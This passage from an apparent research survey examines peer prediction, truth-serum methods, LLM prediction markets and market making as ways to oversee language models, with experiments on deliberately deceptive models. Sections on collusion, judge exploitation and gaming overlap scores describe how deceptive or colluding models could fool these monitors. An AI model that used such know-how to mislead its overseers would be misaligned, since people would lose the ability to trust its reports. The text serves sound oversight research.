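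The second theorem may require a large number of participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of about 2.7, and two priors can differ by at most the same factor. To limit the gain from misreporting to 0.1 per round with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The proof refers to a version of the condition that divides by the square of the permitted gain, which would require many more. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't be used to support its results.

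Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Waggoner and Chen point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that existing methods for eliciting private information without checking it assume something about either what the designer knows about the participants or how the participants' information is structured.

### Retraining a model that had learned to lie

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they tried to undo the damage with peer prediction. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was told to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth of their size. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the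 lowest-scoring one, then trained the model on 120,000 such pairs to make answers like the higher-scoring one more likely.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on an ordinary model judge's verdicts, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The expert could therefore provide a useful reward without being able to answer the questions itself.

However, the same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive. Peer prediction repaired the damage from deceptive training, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can make a model more truthful if the model already answers as well as it can. Also, three of the four participants were honest, so many of the training pairs probably paired an honest answer with a deceptive one.

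The result is weak evidence for Qiu and colleagues' view that peer prediction withstands optimisation pressure, because the training pairs were fixed in advance. The model could not try new answers, see which ones the expert rewarded and produce more of them. When Kenton and colleagues gave a solver that opportunity in their debate experiments, it learned to exploit its judge within a single training run. A comparable test of peer prediction would involve scoring new answers from the model throughout training.

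### Judges and peer prediction across size gaps

A peer-prediction score can also evaluate models that have never trained on it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't support this use, because such a model has no incentive to maximise the score. Only experiments can show whether it works.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models generally earned higher scores. This test involved no deception, so the result for the 405-billion-parameter model, the largest in the paper, is not evidence that peer prediction can detect a lying model of that size.

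The deception tests used participants of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Within each test, the participants were copies of one model, some prompted to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The researchers filtered out passages that admitted the deception. Experts ranged from 0.135 to 7 billion parameters, and each also served as an ordinary judge, rating answers from 1 to 10.

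Judges did worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues call this inverse scaling. They argue that a capable expert can largely work out the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more harm.

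The pattern is less regular than this explanation suggests. In a further test, the researchers paired an honest and a deceptive version of Qwen2.5-7B. The honest one scored higher 78.5% of the time with an expert of 0.36 billion parameters and 80.3% with one of 0.5 billion, but only 44.3%, worse than chance, with one of 3 billion. With an expert as large as the participants, the rate was 74.1%. Size alone doesn't determine whether an expert will work.

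Choosing an expert matters even more if the aim is to reward correct answers. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
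| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The best judge also had a higher correlation than the best expert, so a designer with a sufficiently capable judge would do better to use it. Qiu and colleagues say the correlations are all low because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That explains only part of it, because a score with a bell-curve distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

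They recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it means peer prediction needs some ground truth to set up. It also assumes that an expert that works on questions people can check will work on those they cannot.

Peer prediction scores match accuracy more closely when averaged over many questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy in each field, the correlation was 0.50 overall and about 0.80 in mathematics. But it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with better scores tended to be less accurate. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to comparing two models on many mathematics problems than to deciding whether to accept one answer about history.

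Most of the deceptive participants lied because they were prompted to, a weakness that also limits the debate experiments. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested MisleadLM as well, which Wen and colleagues trained from Llama 2 7B with ordinary human feedback. It learned to mislead evaluators without being told to. Smaller experts were again better at distinguishing its answers from honest ones. This deception is more realistic, but MisleadLM had learned to mislead human raters and had not been trained to mislead a peer-prediction expert.

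The ordinary judges also had at most 7 billion parameters. Small models often fail at tasks that larger ones do easily, so a comparison based on size ratios may not hold when a current frontier model judges one ten times larger. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Scoring about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of processor time with peer prediction, compared with 10 to 30 hours with an ordinary judge.

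### Predicting what another reviewer will write

If the score depends on the full text of an answer, two participants can help the expert predict each other's answers just by writing alike. Lu and colleagues tried to remove this effect in a mechanism for rewarding reviewers of scientific papers. A language model first summarises and rephrases each review to standardise its style. It then estimates how probable a second reviewer's comments are, given the first review. A review that identifies a real gap in a proof should make it easier to predict that another careful reader will mention it.

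A reviewer could still earn a good score by restating the paper's abstract, since other reviews are likely to mention the same topics. A second version gives the language model the abstract and rewards a review only for improving the model's prediction beyond what the abstract alone allows. Lu and colleagues call the abstract a shortcut, meaning something participants can agree on without doing the work.

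They tested both versions on public reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the older GPT-3.5 lowered it further. Both drops were larger when the language model was given the abstract. These differences are averages, so one low score is weak evidence against a particular review. In these tests, people wrote the reviews being predicted. If most reviewers instead used the same language model, their reviews would make similar remarks and predict one another well, and a person with an original criticism could score worse.

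### Asking whether two answers share a source

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaces the probability forecast with a simple question that any commercial model can answer. A model reads two responses and says whether they seem to come from the same task and source. Some pairs are real, such as two summaries of one article, and others are mixed, with responses to different articles. The score is the share of real pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mixed pairs it recognises, minus 1. If these shares are 90% and 80%, the score is 0.7. A model that guesses scores 0 on average.

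This number is a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. This form can't exceed 1. The more common Shannon version, which Qiu and colleagues' score estimates, has no upper limit. Certifying a large Shannon value without assumptions about the responses takes an enormous number of samples. Robertson and Koyejo's theorem implies that doubling the number of samples raises the highest value anyone can reliably certify by only about 1.4 units.

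The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 instructions for translating, summarising or reviewing texts. Some were for faithful work, and others were for distortion or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini then answered the same-source question and also served as an ordinary judge, so differences in the results came from what the researchers asked it and how they combined its answers.

The measure of success is the AUC, here the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with only one faithful response. Guessing gives 0.5. Asking the same-source question gave AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77 on nine collections of texts, while a judge that could also read the source text reached 0.65 to 0.74. Robertson and Koyejo then changed surface features of responses to Reddit posts without changing what the responses meant.

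| Alteration | Same-source question | Judge with source text | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed capitalisation | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Inserted formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Added meaningless characters | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted a repeated pattern | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Before the alterations, the figures were 0.772 for the same-source question and 0.655 for the judge with the source text. Only two of the four alterations clearly worsened that judge's performance, so its main disadvantage was its lower initial accuracy. A judge without the source text was close to guessing throughout.

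The judge could make serious mistakes on paper reviews. When it couldn't see the paper, it scored reviews that misrepresented the paper's methods about as highly as faithful ones, with averages of 0.913 and 0.909, respectively. The corresponding same-source scores were 0.758 and 0.901. But paper reviews were the hardest material for every method, and the same-source question had an AUC of only 0.544 there, perhaps because two honest reviewers can mention different parts of a long paper.

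The alterations were also mild compared with what an agent might learn in training. An agent rewarded for overlap could fill its summary with names and figures from the article, which would make the summary easy to match with others but worse to read. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this attack, and their theoretical guarantee does not cover it. They say that their method measures information shared with peers rather than correctness, and that designers should not use it alone to rank answers.

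### When everyone makes the same mistake

Qiu and colleagues' slides on their paper include a problem that most people get wrong. The task is to find how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The ratio of the radii gives the obvious answer, 3, but going round the large circle adds one more turn. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it also got it wrong.

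If all the participants believe the answer is 3, they will all say so, and their scores will not reveal a problem. The outcome for a participant who knows that 3 is wrong is harder to predict. Suppose this expert starts with a probability of 0.90 that the target will answer 3. After reading an answer of 3, the expert raises this to 0.92, and after reading an answer of 4, lowers it to 0.72.

| Source's belief about the target | Average score for answering 3 | Average score for answering 4 |
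|---|---|---|
| 72% chance of answering 3 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| 90% chance of answering 3 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The first row follows from a shared prior. A source that gets 4 takes its own result as a sign that others may get 4 too, just as the expert does, so it does better by answering honestly. In the second row, the source recognises the problem as a well-known trap and treats its own success as weak evidence that others will succeed. It then does better by giving the popular wrong answer. The first theorem doesn't cover this source, because the expert doesn't share its beliefs about the other participants.

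Qiu and colleagues reply that a better-informed participant can, in principle, teach the expert to predict less informed ones. Someone who solves the circle problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An answer such as "most people divide the radii and get 3, but the path adds a turn" could give the correct solution and still raise the probability the expert assigns to 3. This works only if the participant explains the mistake and the expert knows how to use the explanation. In the general knowledge results, better scores went with lower accuracy, which suggests that one or both conditions often fail, although Qiu and colleagues did not test whether shared misconceptions were the cause.

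Another approach is to ask participants directly what they expect others to say. Prelec introduced this method, called Bayesian Truth Serum, in 2004, and in 2017 he, Seung and McCoy derived a rule from it that chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer. Lu and colleagues describe the standard example, in which participants say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% say yes, but participants on average predict that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the rule correctly chooses it. The prediction for "yes" is so high because even people who know the answer tend to expect others to get it wrong.

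Language models have not yet shown the same advantage. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu asked four models to judge 871 items of code review. Every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. But the method reduced the error in the panel's stated confidence by 21 to 32%, so it may help an overseer decide how far to trust a verdict. Liu attributes the lower accuracy partly to the models' shared training data. If all four models have learned the same misconception, the panel may have no equivalent of the person who knows about Harrisburg.

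The opposite problem arises when only one participant knows an important fact. Suppose an agent notices a flaw in a proof that no other model would find. Mentioning the flaw does not help the expert predict the others' answers, so the agent gains nothing from it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of participants, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one to know something. In the slides, they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. It is least convincing for the most capable model, since that model is the most likely to know something the others don't.

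### Conventions and collusion

Participants could also agree on something other than the truth. Suppose two copies of a model approve a proof whenever it has an even number of pages. An expert who notices from past cases that their verdicts always match, but doesn't discover the rule, will see one verdict and raise the probability it assigns to the other from 0.5 to nearly 1. Each copy then earns about 0.69 per round, more than ten times the average for honest reviewing. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer.

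Such agreements can arise without explicit coordination. Lu and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues (2016) on peer grading, where students can all benefit from the same low-effort shortcut. Giving the predictor the abstract guards against one shortcut, but designers can only guard against shortcuts they have thought of.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, varying how many were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method penalised deception when one copy was deceptive but rewarded it when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With the smaller expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score, whatever the others did.

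These deceptive copies had the same instructions but no shared plan, so they would often have chosen different lies. A group that had agreed on the same false answer would be a harder test. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem and again suggest a larger and more varied group, whose members would find it harder to coordinate. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen et al.) addresses part of the problem with a related mechanism. It proves that agents adjusting to their scores over repeated rounds converge to a truthful equilibrium, though this result also depends on the assumptions of its model.

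### Participants from the same model family

Most of the deception experiments compared copies of one model. Honest copies may resemble one another, so a peer-prediction score might only reward similarity to the majority. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used an honest and a deceptive version of a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The honest participants were therefore not a majority, and no two came from the same family. Smaller experts still did better at identifying the deceptive answers.

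This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But honest models can all agree on the correct answer, while models told to invent falsehoods can choose many different ones. The experiment does not cover questions on which all three families have learned the same falsehood. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly notes that pooling forecasts helps when the members' errors are only weakly correlated, but the jury experiments found substantial correlations even between models from different companies.

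Qiu and colleagues propose adding people to the group, partly because people are likely to differ from the models in what they know and how they would collude. But many people would make the same mistake as the models on a problem like the rolling circle, and few could give an informed answer about a thousand-page proof.

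## Can language models pool scattered information by trading or by reading reports?

Peer prediction pays an agent nothing for noticing a flaw that no other model would find. A prediction market can pay for such private knowledge if the truth eventually becomes known. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. If the contract costs 0.60, a trader who gives the event a probability of 0.75 expects to profit by buying, which raises the price. Other traders can see the rise and infer that someone has evidence for the event. A designer could instead ask each participant for a written report and have one language model read them all.

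### How a market scoring rule pays for information

An ordinary market works badly with only a few traders, because a buyer may have to wait for a seller. The logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson developed in the 2000s, solves this with a program that always offers to trade. Each purchase raises the program's price and each sale lowers it. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁, and holds the contracts until the outcome is known, makes a profit of

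- b ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens
- b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not.

The number b is the liquidity, and the larger it is, the more a trader has to stake to move the price by a given amount. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.47b if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it does not. With b at £100, the trader buys about 139 contracts for £92. The contracts pay £139 in total if the event happens, a profit of £47, and nothing otherwise.

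Each payment is b times the difference between the log scores of the new price and the old one. A trader thinking only about the current trade therefore does best by moving the price to the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 0.8 and the price is 0.5, moving the price to 0.8 earns 0.19b on average, compared with 0.10b for moving it to 0.6 and 0.15b for moving it to 0.9.

Each trader starts at the price where the previous one stopped, so the prices in between cancel out when the profits are added up. The traders' total profit therefore depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome. If the first price is 0.5, the program can lose at most b ln 2, or about 0.69b, so the designer pays no more than that for the forecast.

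### How a price reveals what a trader knows

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used this rule to test whether language models can work out what others know from their trades. Three models trade in turn on a yes-or-no question about a company's profits. The answer depends on three facts, A, B and C, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every model knows how the answer depends on these facts and which trader knows which facts.

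In the easiest version, each trader knows one of three facts, and the answer is yes if at least two of the facts are yes. Here all three are yes. The first trader knows that A is yes. The answer is then yes unless B and C are both no, so the trader should move the price to 0.75. If A had been no, it would have moved the price to 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer from the price that A is yes. Since it also knows that B is yes, it should move the price to 1.

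A market can get stuck at a wrong price if every trader agrees with it, even though their combined knowledge would reveal the error. Economists call a contract separable if this cannot happen, whatever beliefs the traders start with. With a separable contract, as long as the price may still be wrong, some trader could know something that justifies a trade, so the others learn something even when a trader decides not to trade. Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that the price of a separable contract approaches the true value in every equilibrium, whether or not the traders think ahead. The proof assumes fully rational traders and unlimited rounds of trading.

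All four versions of Galanis's question are separable, but they require different amounts of reasoning. In the hardest version, each trader knows two of three facts, and the answer is yes only if exactly two of the three are yes. All three are again yes, so the correct answer is no.

1. The first trader knows that B and C are yes. The answer depends on A, so it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been no, it would have set the price at 0.
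2. The second trader knows that A and C are yes. The answer depends on B, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been no, the second trader would have known the answer. With A yes, B would also have to be yes, since otherwise the first trader would have set the price at 0. With A no, at most one fact could be yes.
3. The third trader knows that A and B are yes. The second trader's price of 0.5 implies that C is yes as well, so the third trader should move the price to 0.

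The third trader has to learn something from a price that did not change. This is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see one another's hats but not their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but their comments while trading gave no sign that they recognised it.

### What happened when models traded

In the two remaining versions, each trader is given one of three facts, and the answer is yes only if all three are yes. In the medium version, the third trader's fact is no, so it can answer without looking at the price. In the hard version, all three facts are yes, and the third trader has to infer the other two.

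Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Eight teams used three copies of one model, and four teams mixed different models. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the models did not have to calculate this. The median probability that markets assigned to the correct answer was nearly 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest.

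In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the true value, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 away from the true value. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

| Version | Models | Close to the truth | Near 0.5 | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
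| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Hardest | January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Hardest | April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

In the hardest version, the stronger models replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5 but found the truth no more often. Since the first two traders should leave the price at 0.5, these teams may have failed only at the last step. For an overseer, a price of 0.5 is much less dangerous than a confident error, but it contains no information about the answer. In the hard version, the four most capable January teams got close to the truth in 43.8% of markets. The improvement to 51.4% could be due to chance, since each group had only 144 markets.

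Galanis used only one combination of facts in each version, so the correct answer was always yes in the hard version and always no in the hardest. A team that tended to push the price up whatever the facts would therefore appear to do well in the hard version and badly in the hardest. The least capable teams' prices drifted towards about 0.75 in both. Some of the apparent success in the hard version is therefore probably luck, and varying the facts would have shown how much.

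Some markets also did much worse than the median. The January traders would have earned about £25 each on average if they had pooled everything they knew, but they lost about £46 each. Their total profit depends only on the first and last prices, so this loss means that the final price had a worse average log score than the uninformed starting price. More capable teams had fewer of these very bad markets, but capability made no clear difference to the median market.

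People also struggle with such problems. Galanis cites laboratory work by Kneeland (2015), who estimated that only 22% of participants could reason reliably through four levels of what others would do. Page and Siemroth (2021) analyzed 664 experimental markets and found that prices incorporated less than half of human traders' private information. A market of models may therefore be no worse than a market of people, but neither models nor people come close to the traders that Ostrovsky's theorem assumes.

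### Talking did not help

Allowing the models to post public comments, as half of the markets did, made no detectable difference to accuracy. Neither did running the markets for longer or instructing the models to maximise profit over all rounds instead of the current one. Galanis presents these results as consistent with the theory, which predicts no effect because rational traders would find the truth anyway. But the models often did not find it, so comments could have improved accuracy substantially. In the hardest version, one honest comment from the first trader would have given the second all the information it needed.

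The result for comments is averaged over all four versions, so the experiment could have missed a benefit limited to the hardest one. It could detect an effect of strategic instructions on the median market in the hardest version, but not in the hard version.

Feedback did not help either. Galanis ran 1,728 further markets in which the prompt described the earlier results, for example that more capable traders earned more and that harder questions led to less accurate prices. The prompt gave no advice on how to infer a fact from a price, so this was a weak test of whether models can learn to trade better. The feedback did lead the models to disclose less in their comments, perhaps because they had read that comments had no effect.

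A trader has a reason to keep its information private while it can still profit from it. After its last trade, its profit depends only on the contracts it holds and the outcome, so a model that planned ahead would have no reason to keep hiding what it knows. In a nine-round market, the first, second and third traders make their last trades in rounds 7, 8 and 9.

Gemini 3 Flash classified each comment as revealing the trader's fact, withholding it or lying about it. In nine-round markets, the odds of a more honest comment were about 1.8 times as high in round 6 as in round 1, although the trader in round 6 still had another turn to come. The first two traders took their last turns in rounds 7 and 8, when they had nothing to lose by disclosing, but the odds in those rounds were not clearly different from round 1. Honesty increased in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end.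 The third trader always moved in those rounds, so the pattern could reflect its position instead of the round numbers.

### One model that reads every report

A model that received all three traders' facts would only need to count to three to answer Galanis's hardest question. Reasoning about the other traders is difficult only because each of them has to communicate through a price. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) shows that a price sometimes cannot convey the information at all.

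The example has two facts, X and Y, each equally likely to be true or false. The answer is their exclusive-or, which is yes if exactly one of them is true. Three players each get a clue about X, and three others each get a clue about Y. Each clue is right two-thirds of the time. A player who learns that X is probably true still knows nothing about Y, which is as likely to make the answer no as yes, so every player's estimate stays at 0.5. If the price is also 0.5, nobody has a reason to trade, so this contract is not separable. A majority vote would also fail, because each player would be guessing.

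A reader can use the clues by taking the more common report about X and the more common report about Y, then combining the two. The more common report is right about 74% of the time for each fact. The combined answer is right when both conclusions are right or both are wrong, which happens about 62% of the time. Della Penna's statement that the players together have enough information to determine the answer with high probability is therefore too optimistic for these numbers. If the clues were right 90% of the time, the combined answer would be right about 95% of the time.

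A designer could also solve this problem with separate markets on X and Y, but would need to know in advance which facts matter and find out later whether each was true. A language model can identify from the reports that two facts need to be combined.

Della Penna proposes two ways to pay the players. If the outcome becomes known, each player receives

payment = α(K − ε)

where ε is the error of the reader's forecast, K is a constant large enough to prevent negative payments, and α sets the scale. Everyone receives the same amount, so a player who makes the forecast worse by lying also lowers its own payment. If the outcome never becomes known, the reader rates how consistent the reports are on a scale from 0 to 1, and each player receives that rating multiplied by a constant β.

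Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium under two assumptions. First, the reader chooses an outcome almost as good as the best one possible given the reports. Second, the players' information overlaps enough that a false report increases the expected error or, if the outcome stays unknown, visibly conflicts with the honest reports. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which amounts to assuming that lying reduces the payment. That assumption holds in the six-player example when the outcome becomes known, because the reader's accuracy falls from 62% to 54% if one player reverses its clue.

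Paying players for consistency has the same weaknesses as peer prediction when only one player knows a fact or when several coordinate on a story. Three honest players with clues about X all give the same report only a third of the time, but they would always agree if they decided beforehand to say that X was true.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether a real model can combine clues by reading them. Qian published the predictions and pass marks before running the study. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 saw the result of a coin toss. Another saw the exclusive-or of that toss and the unknown answer. Each correctly reported a probability of 0.5. A third copy saw both clues and recovered 90% of the available information, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 0.93.

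Qian also combined the first two copies' probabilities with a fixed formula that multiplies them together. The result was again 0.5, because the separate probabilities did not contain the information that mattered. No aggregator, however capable, can recover that information from the numbers alone, and this is the clearest advantage of reading reports over combining forecasts.

The test was easy, however, because the program passed the clues to the reader accurately and in neutral language, and nobody gained by misleading the reader. In a real oversight system, an interested party might write the reports, and the reader would be open to the same persuasion, bias and shared mistakes as any other model judge. A trader that tries to mislead a market must at least risk money on its false price.

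### Winners, bankruptcies and bubbles

Another possible advantage of markets is that they can shift influence towards participants who know more. In Qian's live betting market, three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 observed the same fact, each through a different sensor. One sensor was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, the winning bettors split the pool. The copy with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

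This is selection of the best trader rather than pooling, since the two poorer sensors added nothing to the perfect one. In a second market, two copies with identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The copies tended to bet everything, so if one happened to bet differently from the other and lost, it went bankrupt and could no longer trade. If only the bankrupt trader had some piece of information, that information would no longer affect the price. Capping each bet would reduce this risk.

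Traders can also push a price away from its proper value together. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six models forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 60. But the market price depended on the forecasts:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so a far too optimistic forecast can seem almost right for a while. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They tested 15 models, each in markets with copies of itself. Four produced bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. With three others, including Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60.

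Adding stable models to a market did not reliably stabilize it. When six different models traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles on their own. Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting 60 when it traded with five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B. It began predicting what the others would predict, earned more than they did, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started following the trend, but it made the swings milder.

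These models had no private information, so the experiment tests whether markets are stable, not whether they pool knowledge. It also rewarded forecasts of the price, while a market scoring rule pays according to the event's outcome. A trader who buys an overpriced contract and holds it until the outcome is known will lose money on average. This expected loss does less to deter overpaying if the outcome takes years to emerge, since a trader can profit in the meantime by selling at a still higher price.

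The variation between runs makes it a problem to rely on a single market. Qian saw such variation in a different task, where 20 agents chose between two competing rewards. When the rewards were similar in strength, the agents gathered at or near one in seven runs and near the other in the eighth, under identical conditions. An overseer could repeat a market several times to see how much the final price varies, but this would not reveal a mistake that every run shares.

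### What skill at forecasting shows

In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on real prediction markets. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Over 57 days, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi. They lost an average of 1.1% on another exchange, Polymarket, but they traded there for about half as long and chose from a much larger range of markets, so the two results are not directly comparable.

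A model can forecast well and still lose money, because to profit it must be more accurate than the current price, which already reflects what other traders know, and by enough to cover trading costs. A high win rate doesn't prove that a model forecasts well, since profit also depends on the prices it paid. One version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, which would be very profitable at an average contract price of 0.60 but would lose money at 0.80.

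Ye and colleagues trained a model with the Brier score, and their results are better evidence that models can learn to forecast. But their model forecast alone from news reports, the models in *Prediction Arena* searched public sources, and Todasco's bettors all saw the same questions. None of these models had to work out what another participant privately knew.

A model could be excellent at this kind of forecasting and still fail as the third trader in Galanis's hardest market, where it would have to infer the necessary evidence from another trader's decision to leave the price unchanged. That model could be good at reading reports, because a reader sees the evidence directly. Forecasting skill is therefore more relevant to choosing a model to read reports than to predicting whether a group of models will pool information by trading. But it is weak evidence of how well the model will resist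 a report written to mislead it.

Neither Galanis nor Qian tested both trading and reports on the same private information. A direct comparison would give several models different documents about a question whose answer the researchers know. One group would trade and another would write reports for a single reader, with the same total reward for each group. The researchers would need to vary which answer was correct, so that models could not score well by habitually saying yes, and to reward some participants for misleading the rest. They would also need to compare both results with the forecast of the best-informed participant alone, because a market could match that forecast without combining any information.

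## Could a market give the judge better information?

A market scoring rule pays traders only once the outcome is known, so it cannot be used directly for a question whose answer will never be known. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed using the judge's final opinion as the outcome. One model, the predictor, forecasts the probability the judge will give after hearing the arguments. A second model, the trader, writes the arguments and earns more the further each argument moves the forecast.

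### Two rounds of market making

Suppose the question is whether a long proof is correct.

1. The predictor forecasts that the judge will end up at 0.60.
2. The trader points out that chapter 3 divides by a quantity that could be zero. The predictor lowers its forecast to 0.20, and the trader earns 0.40.
3. In the second round, the trader points out that a lemma in chapter 1 rules out zero. The forecast rises to 0.85, and the trader earns 0.65.
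4. No further argument moves the forecast. The judge reads both arguments and gives the proof a probability of 0.85.

Training then scores each forecast against the judge's 0.85, and the forecast of 0.20 gets the worst score. Over many questions, the predictor should learn to anticipate the reply to such an objection and to forecast about 0.85 throughout. The trader then earns nothing by raising the objection. Honesty should therefore be stable, because the trader profits from a misleading argument only if the predictor fails to anticipate the rebuttal, and training penalises that failure. After training, the developer discards the trader and uses the predictor to answer questions.

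Hubinger compares this with a market whose traders can influence the event they bet on. If contracts on the judge's opinion cost £0.60 each and a trader knew an argument that would raise that opinion to 0.85, it could buy 100 contracts for £60, present the argument, and hold contracts worth £85. A stable price suggests that no trader has such an argument left. A stable forecast should account for every argument the trader could make, whereas in a debate the judge hears the best case for each of two positions.

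The market still forecasts the judge's opinion, however, and Hubinger acknowledges that a judge might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, he would let the trader question a saved copy of the model that made an earlier argument and look for contradictions. A lie that the next round exposes would not change the final forecast. This questioning does nothing to stop the predictor, which is the model people would go on to use, from becoming deceptive.

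The scheme also needs both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only for its reward in the current round. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward in total. For this reason, Christiano had rejected an earlier proposal by Grace to reward a liar for changing the listener's mind. Hubinger replies that most safety proposals need some form of myopia, and that myopia within a single round may be easier to verify because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans ahead at all. That still requires reliable tools for inspecting a model's internals.

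The forecasts might also never settle. Suppose the question is how many of 100 coins landed heads. The judge counts the heads the trader has revealed and adds half the number of unseen coins. If the trader always reveals every coin, the predictor can state the true total from the start, and the trader earns nothing. A trader that reveals coins unpredictably does better, because the predictor cannot tell which ones the judge will have seen. A strictly myopic trader would not plan this, but training could still favour the habit because it earns more.

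### How hard a problem could it solve?

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) argues that market making could in principle help a judge with harder problems than debate can. The argument uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Hubinger treats the judge as a program that runs quickly, assumes that the models play perfectly, and works out which problems the judge can then answer. Basic debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A form of market making reaches R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve.

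To get that far, the trader must be able to cite the predictor's answers to simpler questions. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a list of 1,000 numbers. The trader reports that the predictor gives 2,480 for the first half of the list and 2,610 for the second, so the total is 5,090. The judge checks only that last addition. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, it has to be right about this one too, since otherwise the trader could profit by exposing the error.

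The judge therefore relies on answers it cannot check. Halving a list always produces simpler questions, but a disagreement about a policy may have no obvious simpler parts. Two wrong answers can then support each other, as when 8 − 5 = 2 follows from 2 + 5 = 8 and vice versa.

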